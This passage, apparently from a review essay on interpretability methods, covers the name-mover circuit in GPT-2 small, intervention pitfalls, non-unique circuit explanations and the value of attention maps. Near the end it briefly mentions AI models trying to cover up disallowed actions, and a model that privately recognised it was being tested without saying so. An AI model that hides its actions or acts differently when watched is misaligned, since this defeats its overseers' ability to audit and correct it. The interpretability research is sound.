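| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry this signal to the last position, where it lowers the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
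| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly copy names, and contribute much more when the name movers are removed |

Some of these labels have weaker evidence than others. Wang and colleagues say they did not examine the weights of the duplicate-token heads to confirm how those heads detect a match. They also call three heads in the first half of the table "fuzzy", because those heads spread their attention over several tokens.

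### What do the S-inhibition heads pass on?

To test what information travels along a connection, and not just whether the connection matters, researchers use interchange interventions. They choose two prompts that differ in one respect, predict the new answer, and then copy the internal state that supposedly represents this difference from one run to the other.

The state in question may be only part of an activation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the general operation as

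ĥ = A⁻¹((I − D) A h_target + D A h_source)

where A is a matrix that re-expresses the activation in new coordinates, D selects the coordinates that supposedly carry the variable, and I is the identity matrix. If the target is (2, 5) and the source is (7, 1) in those coordinates, and D selects the first, the result is (7, 5).

Wang and colleagues exchanged the full outputs of the S-inhibition heads. They suspected that these heads pass on two things, the repeated name ("John") and the position where it first occurred. Swapping the names in the first clause gives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which keeps the repeated name but changes its first position. Other sentences change the name but keep the position, or change both. They inserted the heads' outputs from these sentences into runs on the original prompts, and the table shows the resulting logit difference.

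| Repeated name in the inserted output | Position as in the original | Position swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A negative value means that the model gave "John" the higher probability. Changing only the position reversed the answer, while changing only the name weakened the right answer but didn't reverse it. When both changed, the name movers attended to "John" and copied it. The S-inhibition heads thus mainly pass on where the repeated name first occurred.

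The earlier duplicate-token and induction heads supply this pointer. When the researchers patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with the positions swapped, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Patching from sentences with a different repeated name at the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests a whole hypothesis this way. A hypothesis about a head implies that certain inputs are equivalent for that head. The experimenter replaces the head's activations with ones drawn at random from those inputs, and the model's behaviour should stay the same if the hypothesis is right. For example, if the S-inhibition heads passed on only a position, sentences with random names in the same positions would be equivalent. Inserting the heads' outputs from such sentences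 should then have left the logit difference at 3.55, but it fell to 2.45, which is enough to reject the claim that only position matters. If the hypothesis is that the heads also pass on the name, the replacements must come from sentences that repeat "John" in the same position, though the recipient, place or gift may differ.

### Running the circuit alone

Testing each step does not show whether the steps together are enough, so Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit. The remaining heads produced a logit difference of about 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's 3.56. The researchers call this faithfulness. The test left all the MLP layers in place. When they removed every MLP after the first layer, the model could not do the task, so the 26 heads are not enough without those MLPs.

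A high score is also easier to get than it looks. A much smaller circuit, with no negative or backup name movers and fewer early heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit did.

The second criterion, completeness, is harder to meet. A complete circuit should behave like the model whichever of the circuit's heads we remove from both. Suppose a model contains two groups of heads that can each find "Mary", and a researcher has discovered only one group. That group alone reproduces the answer, so it counts as faithful. But if we remove it from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still answers correctly using the other group.

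When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or whole classes of heads, the gap between circuit and model stayed small. They then searched step by step for the sets that widened the gap most, and found some that raised it to as much as 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference. The circuit therefore failed the strictest test of completeness. The sets found by this search mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't say what the missing heads were doing.

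The last criterion, minimality, requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each of the 26 heads, the researchers found a set of other heads to remove first, so that then removing the head itself changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original size. This threshold is low, and some heads barely met it.

### The story clause by clause

The experiments support only part of the original story, which was that the model attends to "Mary", works out who got the drink, and then outputs "Mary".

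| The story | What the experiments support | Did it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| The model attends to "Mary" | Three late heads do so at the last position | Yes, for these heads |
| It works out who got the drink | Earlier heads detect that "John" is repeated and reduce later heads' attention to it | No |
| It does this after attending to "Mary" | Detecting the repetition comes first and directs the attention to "Mary" | No, the order is reversed |
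| It outputs "Mary" | The name movers copy the name, while two other heads lower its logit | Yes, with heads that oppose it |
| It does so because it attended to "Mary" | The answer changes when the name movers attend elsewhere, but other heads can partly replace them | Partly |

The vague step is now a specific operation that can be tested. If the model looks for a repeated name, a second "Mary" should confuse it, but the repetition shouldn't matter if the model works out who received the drink. Wang and colleagues wrote passages in which John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day, and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time. When the middle sentence mentioned John instead, the model preferred "John" only 0.4% of the time, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

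This is good evidence for the repeated-name account, and it shows where the account stops applying. But the researchers point out that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit. They also had no full explanation of what happened inside the model, where the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John".

### When other heads compensate

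Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers they knew about to check whether they had found them all. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads now contributed much more and the negative name movers pushed less strongly against the answer. Someone who saw only this result would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same thing in a 7-billion-parameter model. They resample-ablated whole attention layers during factual recall, averaging over 15 replacement prompts because results varied widely from one prompt to another. When they removed one attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the right answer, and some MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer contributes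 10 to a logit, removing it would lower that logit by only 3.

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. But McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it.

An apparent repair can also occur because a later component stops counteracting the one that was removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though nothing has taken over the first component's role. Rushing and Nanda also found that layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream, accounts for part of the recovery.

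Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that backup heads in general don't suddenly switch on when other heads fail. They gradually changed the signal from two of the name movers, from its normal value to its value with the names swapped, and measured the contributions of the ten circuit heads in the layers above. If a backup head switches on, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. In seven of the ten, the contribution instead changed along a nearly straight line, always in the opposite direction to the change in the name movers. Two others hardly responded. The last had a curved response, which became straight when the researchers also controlled the copy suppression head.

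The copy suppression head had the strongest response, seven times that of the next head. Much of what looked like backup in this circuit was therefore a reduction in suppression. The straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch within the range tested, but they come from ten heads on one task in GPT-2 small. Ahmad and colleagues found similar lines for 68 of 81 directions in four larger models that were judging whether statements were true or false.

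Researchers can guard against compensation in several ways. Path patching can measure a head's direct effect by holding the other heads at their normal outputs. Denoising can reveal a backup head that noising misses. Researchers can also remove heads in groups, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and too many larger groups to test them all. Removing a larger group can also have a smaller effect. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated only the 26 heads of the circuit, the logit difference fell by about 4.7, but when they ablated all 144 heads, it fell by 3.68.

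### Activations the model never produces

An intervention can also mislead by putting the model in a state that no real input would cause. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with activations that always lie within a circle. If the circle has radius 1 and is centred at zero, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural activations. But an interchange that takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. In real models, they found that three common kinds of intervention also produced activations that departed from the natural ones.

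Ablating a head by setting its output to 0 doesn't necessarily remove its signal. Suppose the output is 3 on one sentence and 1 when the names are swapped. The midpoint, 2, carries no information about which name is correct. Changing the output from 3 to 0 moves it twice as far past the midpoint as swapping the names would, so ablation can favour the wrong name even more strongly than the swap does.

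Mean ablation avoids this on average but not on every sentence. If a head's output is 3.1 on one sentence and 2.9 with the names swapped, replacing 3.1 with a general average of 2 changes it 5.5 times as much as the swap would. Ahmad and colleagues found that mean ablation moved one name mover's output outside the range between its two natural values on 40% of sentence pairs, and another's on only 8%.

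An intervention that pushes activations outside the range they take on real text is often harmless, because the unusual part of the activation may not affect later layers. Grant and colleagues worry more about an intervention that produces the predicted answer through a mechanism the model never uses on real text, because the experimenter would then take the result as support for a false account.

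Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, deliberately built such routes by adding hidden pathways to four language models, so they could tell which interventions succeeded only because of the additions. The pathways were inactive on all the test sentences. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", measuring how far patched activations lay from natural ones did worse than chance at identifying the misleading interventions, because these tended to look more natural than interventions that didn't depend on the added pathways.

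A check on the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen kept each neuron in those layers within the range it has in ordinary runs that give the same answer, then measured how much of the decision remained. Given a random pair of interventions, one misleading and one not, the check ranked the misleading one as more suspicious 82 to 100% of the time when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the rate was 39 to 70% in the three larger models, where guessing would give 50%.

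In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. This is reassuring for the circuit in GPT-2 small, although the check can miss unusual combinations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one method on subject–verb agreement. For that method, the experimenters first exclude the directions that normally carry the answer, then search for another direction that changes it, so it was more likely to find an unnatural route.

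The best precaution is to take replacement values from sentences as similar as possible to the original, and to avoid scaling activations far beyond their usual size. When researchers train a method to find the right directions, they can also penalise results far from natural activations. Grant and colleagues did this in a 7-billion-parameter model without losing accuracy, but their penalty applies to harmless departures as well as harmful ones.

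### The circuit since 2022

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and the 2022 circuit is now mainly useful as a well-studied test case. Later work has supported the circuit's central connection. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) point out that a head that contributes 0.5 to the logit difference might contribute much less once an earlier head has changed. Patching one head at a time generally can't rule this out. They therefore measured the effect of replacing a name mover's output twice, once while an S-inhibition head was in its normal state and once while that head was altered.

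The two effects typically differed by only 2.62%, which would change a contribution of 0.5 by about 0.013. The S-inhibition head can still change what the name mover outputs, but it hardly changes how much a given output contributes to the answer. The differences were similarly small in a planned repetition on 24 new prompts. Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

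Other studies have found limits to how widely the account applies. Besides the effect of name order in GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues found that small changes in wording changed the circuits in Pythia-160M. Across four languages, the same components were often involved, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. A single diagram averaged over many sentences hides these differences.

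Retraining can change the circuit too. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, used an interchange intervention to count how many heads carry the answer. They paired prompts that repeat different names, replaced the outputs of a set of heads at the last position with those from the other prompt, and checked whether the model switched to the other prompt's answer. In GPT-2 small, no single head or pair switched the answer more than 90% of the time, but a set of three did. These may not be the three name movers, because the S-inhibition heads also act at the last position. Five models with the same design, trained from different random starting points, each needed only two heads. Ten models from separate training runs of Pythia-160M differed even more. Two needed one head, four needed two, three needed at least three, and the smallest set found for the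 last model had five. All ten chose the right name at least 91% of the time.

He and colleagues also found that researchers often test too few prompts. When a set of heads fell half a percentage point short of good enough, estimates from 100 prompts still showed it as good enough 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts did so 16% of the time. They propose testing fresh pairs of prompts until the evidence reaches a preset standard. With this procedure, they confirmed 220 of 223 claims about small sets of heads in seven newer models, the largest with 7.6 billion parameters. The claims are only that some small set of heads is enough to change the answer, so finding out what the heads do would take further experiments.

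## Can different stories pass the same tests?

He and colleagues confirmed that a small set of heads can carry an answer, but another set might have been able to do so too. Similarly, passing tests doesn't show that a whole account of a model is right if a rival account would have passed them too. Nobody can list all the rival accounts of a language model, but it is possible to do so for a network with a handful of neurons.

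### Every circuit in a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then searched for explanations in the two ways researchers use on larger models.

One way to explain a model is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 of them always gave the right answer. For each of these circuits, they listed the ways to label its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted the neurons' activations. The circuits had an average of 536 such labelings each, or about 45,500 in total.

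The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. They took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searched for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps, testing each candidate with interchange interventions. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and the search found 159 successful ways in all to match their steps to neurons.

We can learn little about causal testing from the larger number, because the labels only had to fit the activations on ordinary inputs. For one circuit in a second network of the same kind, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings, two of which differ only in the last step. In one, the output neuron reverses the value of a neuron in the layer below. In the other, it copies the value of that neuron's neighbour. The two lower neurons always have opposite values, so both readings fit every input. But the readings imply different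 outputs if only one of those neurons is changed, so an intervention could distinguish between them. A test of minimality would probably also exclude some of the 85 circuits for having superfluous connections.

The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because they had already passed intervention tests. Still, such tests can rule out many explanations. Méloux and colleagues tried 56 logical formulas for XOR on the second network and could match only four to it.

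The number of accounts grew quickly with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one reading in the circuit-first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement in the algorithm-first search. Training a network to compute up to four gates at once reduced the number of accounts but still left far more than one.

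These are toy networks, and nobody has made such a count for a language model. Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that the problem might disappear in large language models, but think anyone who expects this has to show why.

### Matching a network to any algorithm

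In a language model, researchers rarely expect a variable to have a neuron of its own. They often train an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates, some of which should hold the variable. They then swap those coordinates between two runs and convert the result back. With φ for the map and D for the choice of coordinates, the new activation is

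ĥ = φ⁻¹((I − D) φ(h_target) + D φ(h_source))

This is Grant and colleagues' formula with a function in place of the matrix. If the network's answers match the algorithm's after every such swap, researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this condition is almost empty if φ can be any invertible function. Under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. Roughly, the argument goes like this:

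1. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer. So φ can treat each input separately, like a lookup table.
2. For each input, we can calculate the value that the algorithm's variable would have and let φ put that value in a coordinate of its own.
3. After a swap, the coordinates combine one input with a value borrowed from another. The algorithm specifies an answer for this combination.
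4. In every layer, there is some activation that makes the network give that answer. We can choose φ so that its inverse turns the combination into such an activation.

The match between the network and the algorithm comes from the map here. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct, be able to produce every answer, and have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The theorem therefore covers absurd algorithms too. For the prompt about Mary and John, an algorithm could record whether the sentence has an even number of letters, then output the right name if the record is correct and the wrong name if it isn't. It would output the right name for every sentence, because the record is always correct in an ordinary run. Nobody would believe that GPT-2 small works this way, but some alignment map would make the algorithm pass the test.

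Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and an algorithm with one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Their most complex maps, neural networks with eight layers, matched the algorithm perfectly to Pythia models whose weights were still random and which could not do the task at all.

Restricting φ to linear functions blocks the argument, because a linear map can't treat each input separately. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the linear map came close to a perfect match only when the model was fully trained, and the map's score roughly followed the model's accuracy. A test that detects something in the model should behave this way.

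But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that this isn't always true. Linear maps might miss variables the model uses, unrestricted maps can find variables it doesn't, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a level of complexity in between. Their linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

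Testing a map on new examples is a practical check, however. An elaborate map trained on sentences with some names did badly on sentences with other names. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited set of examples and apply it to new ones.

The theorem also doesn't undermine the main experiments on the Mary and John circuit. Wang and colleagues exchanged the whole outputs of heads, so they used no trained map that could have performed the computation instead of the model.

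### A direction that the model doesn't use

Even a linear search can find something that plays no part in the model's normal processing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied interventions that patch a single direction in an activation and leave the rest unchanged. To patch direction v from prompt A into prompt B, one computes

h_patched = h_B + (p_A − p_B) v

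where p_A and p_B measure how far each prompt's activation extends along v.

They use a simple example to explain what can go wrong. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first differs between prompts A and B, but later layers ignore it. The second could switch the model's answer if it rose to 1, but it is 0 on both prompts. Prompt A gives (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0).

Next we patch along the diagonal, v = (0.71, 0.71). Prompt A's activation has a component of 0.71 along v and prompt B's has −0.71, so the patch adds 1.41 × v, or (1, 1), to prompt B's activation, giving (0, 1). The second number has risen to 1, so the answer switches. If we instead replace prompt B's whole activation with prompt A's, we get (1, 0), and the answer stays the same. The partial patch switched the answer by using a difference that doesn't affect the model's output to activate a pathway that is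 dormant on both prompts. The switch therefore doesn't show that the diagonal carries the difference between the prompts.

In the Mary and John task, Makelov and colleagues found a direction inside one MLP layer that seemed to carry the position of the names, although that layer contributed almost nothing to the circuit. They expect many such directions, because many directions in an MLP layer's internal activations don't affect its output.

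The illusion may also explain Hase and colleagues' puzzling result about editing facts. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of a layer's weights. Such an edit could therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer had stored the fact.

The pathway would not really be dormant if the layer contained two signals about the names that normally cancel each other out, and the patch revealed one by changing only the other. Makelov and colleagues find this unlikely, because almost every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a model would have to contain such a pair.

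Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had developed the search method, replied in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, one argument in the reply was that the directions the method finds still let researchers predict and manipulate the model's behaviour. That is a good defence if the aim is to control the model. But the claim that GPT-2 small answered "Mary" because of a certain direction is about an ordinary run, in which the dormant pathway did nothing.

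Makelov and colleagues do not reject the method. They used it to find another direction for the position of the names, and this direction held up when they examined how the model's components used it. They consider patches to the residual stream less prone to the illusion than patches inside an MLP layer.

### A score for the circuit or for the ablation?

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that seemingly insignificant changes to the ablation method can greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score.

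For example, heads inside the circuit may work properly only if a head outside it sends them a signal that is the same on every sentence. Mean ablation keeps that signal, so the circuit gets a high score, whereas zero ablation removes it and the circuit fails.

Neither score is wrong. With mean ablation, the circuit only has to account for what varies between the sentences, such as which name is repeated, while zero ablation also requires it to supply everything the sentences have in common. As Miller and colleagues put it, the task a circuit must perform depends on the ablation used to test it. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for their circuit is therefore relative to sentences with three unrelated names, and a rival circuit could outscore theirs under another ablation.

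### When are two accounts really rivals?

Two accounts of the same model can both be true if they describe it at different levels. "The late heads copy the name that isn't repeated" is compatible with a table of the feature pairs that make those heads attend to "Mary". But this doesn't explain the results for XOR, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the question and the level of description the same. The two readings of the output neuron, for example, are conflicting accounts of the same connections.

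New inputs can often distinguish between accounts that really differ. This was hardly possible for XOR, which has only four combinations of inputs, but a language model can be given any number of new sentences. Wang and colleagues used passages with a second "Mary" to test whether the model looked for a repeated name or worked out who received the drink, and Sutter and colleagues' elaborate maps failed on new names. Interventions provide more test cases, as they could for the output neuron.

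Some accounts might still agree on every input and every intervention. Méloux and colleagues compare this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. If two accounts were equivalent in this way, it is hard to see what anyone would lose by using one instead of the other.

An account may be good enough long before anyone has ruled out all its rivals. Someone who wants to know when GPT-2 small will name the wrong person needs to know that it responds to repeated names, but may not care which backup heads are involved. Editing the model takes more care, because accounts that predict the same answers can predict different effects from an edit.

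The same question came up in 2019, when Jain and Wallace found alternative attention weights that left a prediction unchanged. The classifier had not used those weights. Anyone could see which weights it had used, and the alternatives didn't change that. Non-uniqueness is worse for circuits in this respect, because the competing accounts of the XOR network all describe the same unaltered network, and we don't know which is right. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that the alternative attention weights had been detached from the model that produced them, but no similar objection applies to the XOR accounts.

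In other respects, circuits have stronger support than attention maps. The larger worry about attention was that a prediction might not depend on the attention weights at all. When a circuit has passed intervention tests, we know at least that the output depends on its parts. Several circuits can also be real at once, because a network uses all its connections in every run. Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence of attention as "an explanation; not the explanation" applies equally to a circuit that is one of several.

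But the defence has the same limit in both cases. If two circuits could each have produced "Mary", we can't tell how much one contributed in the actual run by showing that it is sufficient. Anyone who rejects attention maps merely because alternatives exist should, to be consistent, reject most circuits too. A better reason to doubt either kind of explanation is a specific rival that fits all the results so far and predicts a different outcome for a test nobody has run.

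### How complete can an account be?

Researchers would have fewer competing explanations to rule out if they could read a network like a computer program, with each connection meaning the same thing in every context. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call this an ambitious hope and study one obstacle to it. Researchers think models represent more features than they have dimensions, so two features that are never active together can still have a strong connection in the weights. Someone reading the weights could then credit the connection with a function it doesn't have. Researchers had already found many unused connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Turner and colleagues returned to a single-layer transformer to study the problem closely.

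Cammarata is much more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata argues that researchers were wrong about why some neurons seem to do several unrelated things. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata thinks we can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, but calls this a working hypothesis. If this is right, it will be easier to propose accounts of how a large model works, but researchers will still have to test how the neurons interact to produce an answer.

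Two of the best-known interpretability teams have turned to other goals. Anthropic's team, which developed attribution graphs and QK attribution, long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now concentrates more on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so people may catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes. Another is the growing need to investigate unwanted behaviour, including models' attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Google DeepMind's team had already moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*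 (2025).

These decisions suggest that neither team expects to need a complete account of a large model for the safety work it considers most urgent. They don't show that such an account is impossible. They also don't lower the standard for explaining a particular behaviour, because that standard never required a complete account.

The evidence needed depends on the claim. A monitor that warns of bad behaviour can be useful without explaining it, just as a barometer is useful for predicting storms. But Lindsey writes about finding the root causes of a model's behaviour, which is a causal question. An investigator who says that a model hid an action because of something in its instructions has to show that the model would have acted differently without that part of the instructions.

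This also applies to new tools that directly generate stories about a model's internals. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without saying so. The descriptions are easy to read and sound plausible, but the training explicitly rewarded only accurate reconstruction, not faithfulness, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies in other ways, such as varying the prompt.

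## What are attention maps good for?

An attention map can be useful without explaining anything. It also takes little extra computation, because the model computes the weights anyway, although some fast implementations don't store them and researchers have to recalculate them. The maps have been most useful as a source of hypotheses and least useful for judging whether a prediction is right.

### Finding something to test

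A small attention weight is often more informative than a large one, which shows only that the head could have taken something from that position. If a head gives a position a weight of 0.001 and the value vector there has an ordinary length, the head took almost nothing directly from that position. The same information could still have arrived through another head or position.

Researchers can learn a little more by changing the input. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about X-rays. Its heatmaps for the same chest X-ray differ between a question about a collapsed lung and one about broken ribs, so they depend on the question as well as the image. In some cases the map covers the right region but the answer is wrong, which the developers compare to a person looking in the right place but drawing the wrong conclusion. This explanation is a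 hypothesis, because the model might instead have ignored the region and given the most common answer to such questions. Researchers could test this by hiding the region in many images and measuring how often the answer changes.

A language model's attention map for a repeated string of letters may show each letter in the second copy attending a fixed distance back. An induction head would produce this map, but so would a head that always attends that many positions back, whatever the letters are. Changing the distance between the copies would tell the two apart. Tools such as HeadVis make it quick to try new inputs.

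Researchers can also avoid picking maps that suit their story by choosing which heads to study before looking at the maps. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* ranks the heads by patching each one, keeps those needed to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right letter, and only then looks at their maps. The maps help suggest what these heads do, which patching alone doesn't reveal.

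### Which inputs mattered?

Even critics of attention as explanation, such as Bastings and Filippova (2020), accept that its role in a model is worth studying. Their paper, *The elephant in the interpretability room*, points out that papers on attention often don't state what the explanation is for or who will read it. The goal is usually to find the words that mattered most to a prediction, and the implied reader is a developer, who needs a faithful answer more than a plausible one. Bastings and Filippova argue that there is no good reason to prefer attention for this purpose over input saliency methods, which are designed to score each input by its relevance to the output.

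Some saliency methods use gradients, some divide the output score among the inputs layer by layer, and others blank out each word and measure the change in the output. Most account for the whole path from the input words to the output. An attention weight describes a single point on that path, where the vectors may already contain information from other words.

Bastings and Filippova also distinguish how sensitive a model is to an input from how much that input contributes to the output. Suppose a model's score is 3x + 0.5y, with x = 0.1 and y = 4. The gradient is 3 for x and 0.5 for y, so the score is more sensitive to x. But x contributes only 0.3 to the score, while y contributes 2. Multiplying each gradient by its input, a common saliency method, gives these contributions.

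Convenience is a weak reason to use attention maps, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. Researchers had also been judging attention by how well it matched gradients, which raises the question of why they didn't use the gradients directly. Even in translation, where reading attention had seemed most reasonable, Ding and colleagues found that saliency methods matched words to their translations better than attention did.

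The argument is convincing about the goal, but it depends on saliency methods achieving that goal. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that some of these methods are unreliable, and that blanking out a word may change the output simply because the resulting input is unusual. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, describes an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues trained an image model on handwritten digits with random labels, so that it could do no better than guess. Many saliency methods still produced sensible-looking maps of the digits, much like those for a properly trained model. Only two of the methods they tested fully passed their checks. Later work suggested that such a failure can depend on the combination of method, network and task, so a method that fails in one setting isn't necessarily unreliable in others. But a developer who switches from attention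 to saliency still has to check the result.

### When the methods disagree

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, repeated Jain and Wallace's comparison using newer methods and added the transformer DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They used attention rollout for the transformer and raw attention weights for a recurrent model. They compared these with five saliency methods on 500 texts from each of five datasets, using Kendall's τ. The table gives the range of average correlations, excluding two pairs of saliency methods where one method is built on the other.

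| Model and task | Attention and saliency methods | Saliency methods with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, all five datasets | 0.05 to 0.27 | 0.00 to 0.29 |
| Recurrent model, film reviews | 0.11 to 0.25 | 0.44 to 0.87 |

In the transformer, the saliency methods correlated with one another about as weakly as they did with attention. Even two methods that approximate the same quantity had a correlation of at most 0.18.

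If only one ranking of the words can be right, at least one of two methods that disagree must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which, or whether both are. The methods may also measure different things, since a gradient measures the effect of changing a word slightly and deletion measures the effect of removing it. Noise among unimportant words, which Jain and Wallace had acknowledged, also lowers τ. For one film review, almost all the methods highlighted the word "technically", yet their average τ was 0.01.

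The results for film reviews are less favorable to attention. The saliency methods mostly agreed with each other, including one that hides words instead of using gradients, but attention gave different results. This is some evidence that attention was the inaccurate measure in those models, though different methods can share a mistake.

Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations fit human intuition for the task. That would test plausibility, but testing faithfulness requires changing the input and seeing what the model does.

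### Fitting attention to experiments

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use such changes to learn which heads' maps are worth reading. Their method, AT2, gives each head *h* a coefficient θₕ and scores a part *s* of the input by

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ aₕ(s)

where aₕ(s) is the attention that the head gives to *s*, averaged over the response. They fit the coefficients in three steps:

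1. Collect 2,000 prompts with the model's responses.
2. For each prompt, block attention to about half of the tokens at random and record how probable the original response is now. Do this 32 times.
3. Adjust the coefficients until the summed scores of the tokens that remain predict these results as well as possible.

This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but only once. AT2 can then score the inputs behind a new response without further ablations.

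In their example, a model reads a report on an American football game and states the length of a player's shortest field goal. One head attends strongly to the distances of the player's field goals, while two others attend to apparently unrelated words. To see why averaging fails, suppose one head gives "21" a weight of 0.6 and "stadium" 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.8. Averaging makes "stadium" seem more important, by 0.45 to 0.35. If we instead multiply the first head's weights by a coefficient of 2 and the second's by 0.1, then add them, "21" scores 1.21 and "stadium" 0.28.

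AT2 matched methods that run dozens of ablations for every new response, even in a model where averaged attention did badly. Coefficients from a general dataset worked about as well as ones from the task itself. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to remove less relevant passages from a prompt, which improved the model's answers to questions that require combining two passages.

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, extended the idea to models that reason about images. They divided each image into regions and tested how well each method's scores predicted the effect of hiding each region. These are the average rank correlations for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

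| Method | Correlation with real effects | Seconds per ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Gradient with respect to the image | 0.64 | 2.80 |
| Dividing the output score layer by layer | 0.71 | 2.60 |
| Fitted attention | 0.72 | 0.02 |

Averaged attention did only slightly better than random scores, while the fitted version matched the best of the slow methods. The maps contained the information, but nobody could have extracted it without the experiments. The coefficients also transferred imperfectly, since those fitted to mathematics problems scored 0.72 on mathematics and 0.54 on documents.

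These methods estimate which inputs mattered, but they don't show how the model used them. The experiments remove tokens or image regions, not heads, so a high coefficient means that a head's attention is a good sign of which inputs matter, even though the head itself might contribute nothing.

The scores also have limits as attributions. When two sentences each contain the answer, either can make up for the loss of the other, as backup heads do, and no sum of separate scores can express this. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also point out that the scores are a poor guide to why the model chose one word over another. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its attention probably reflects the evidence for both, even though the response contains only "cat".

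### Building the limits into the model

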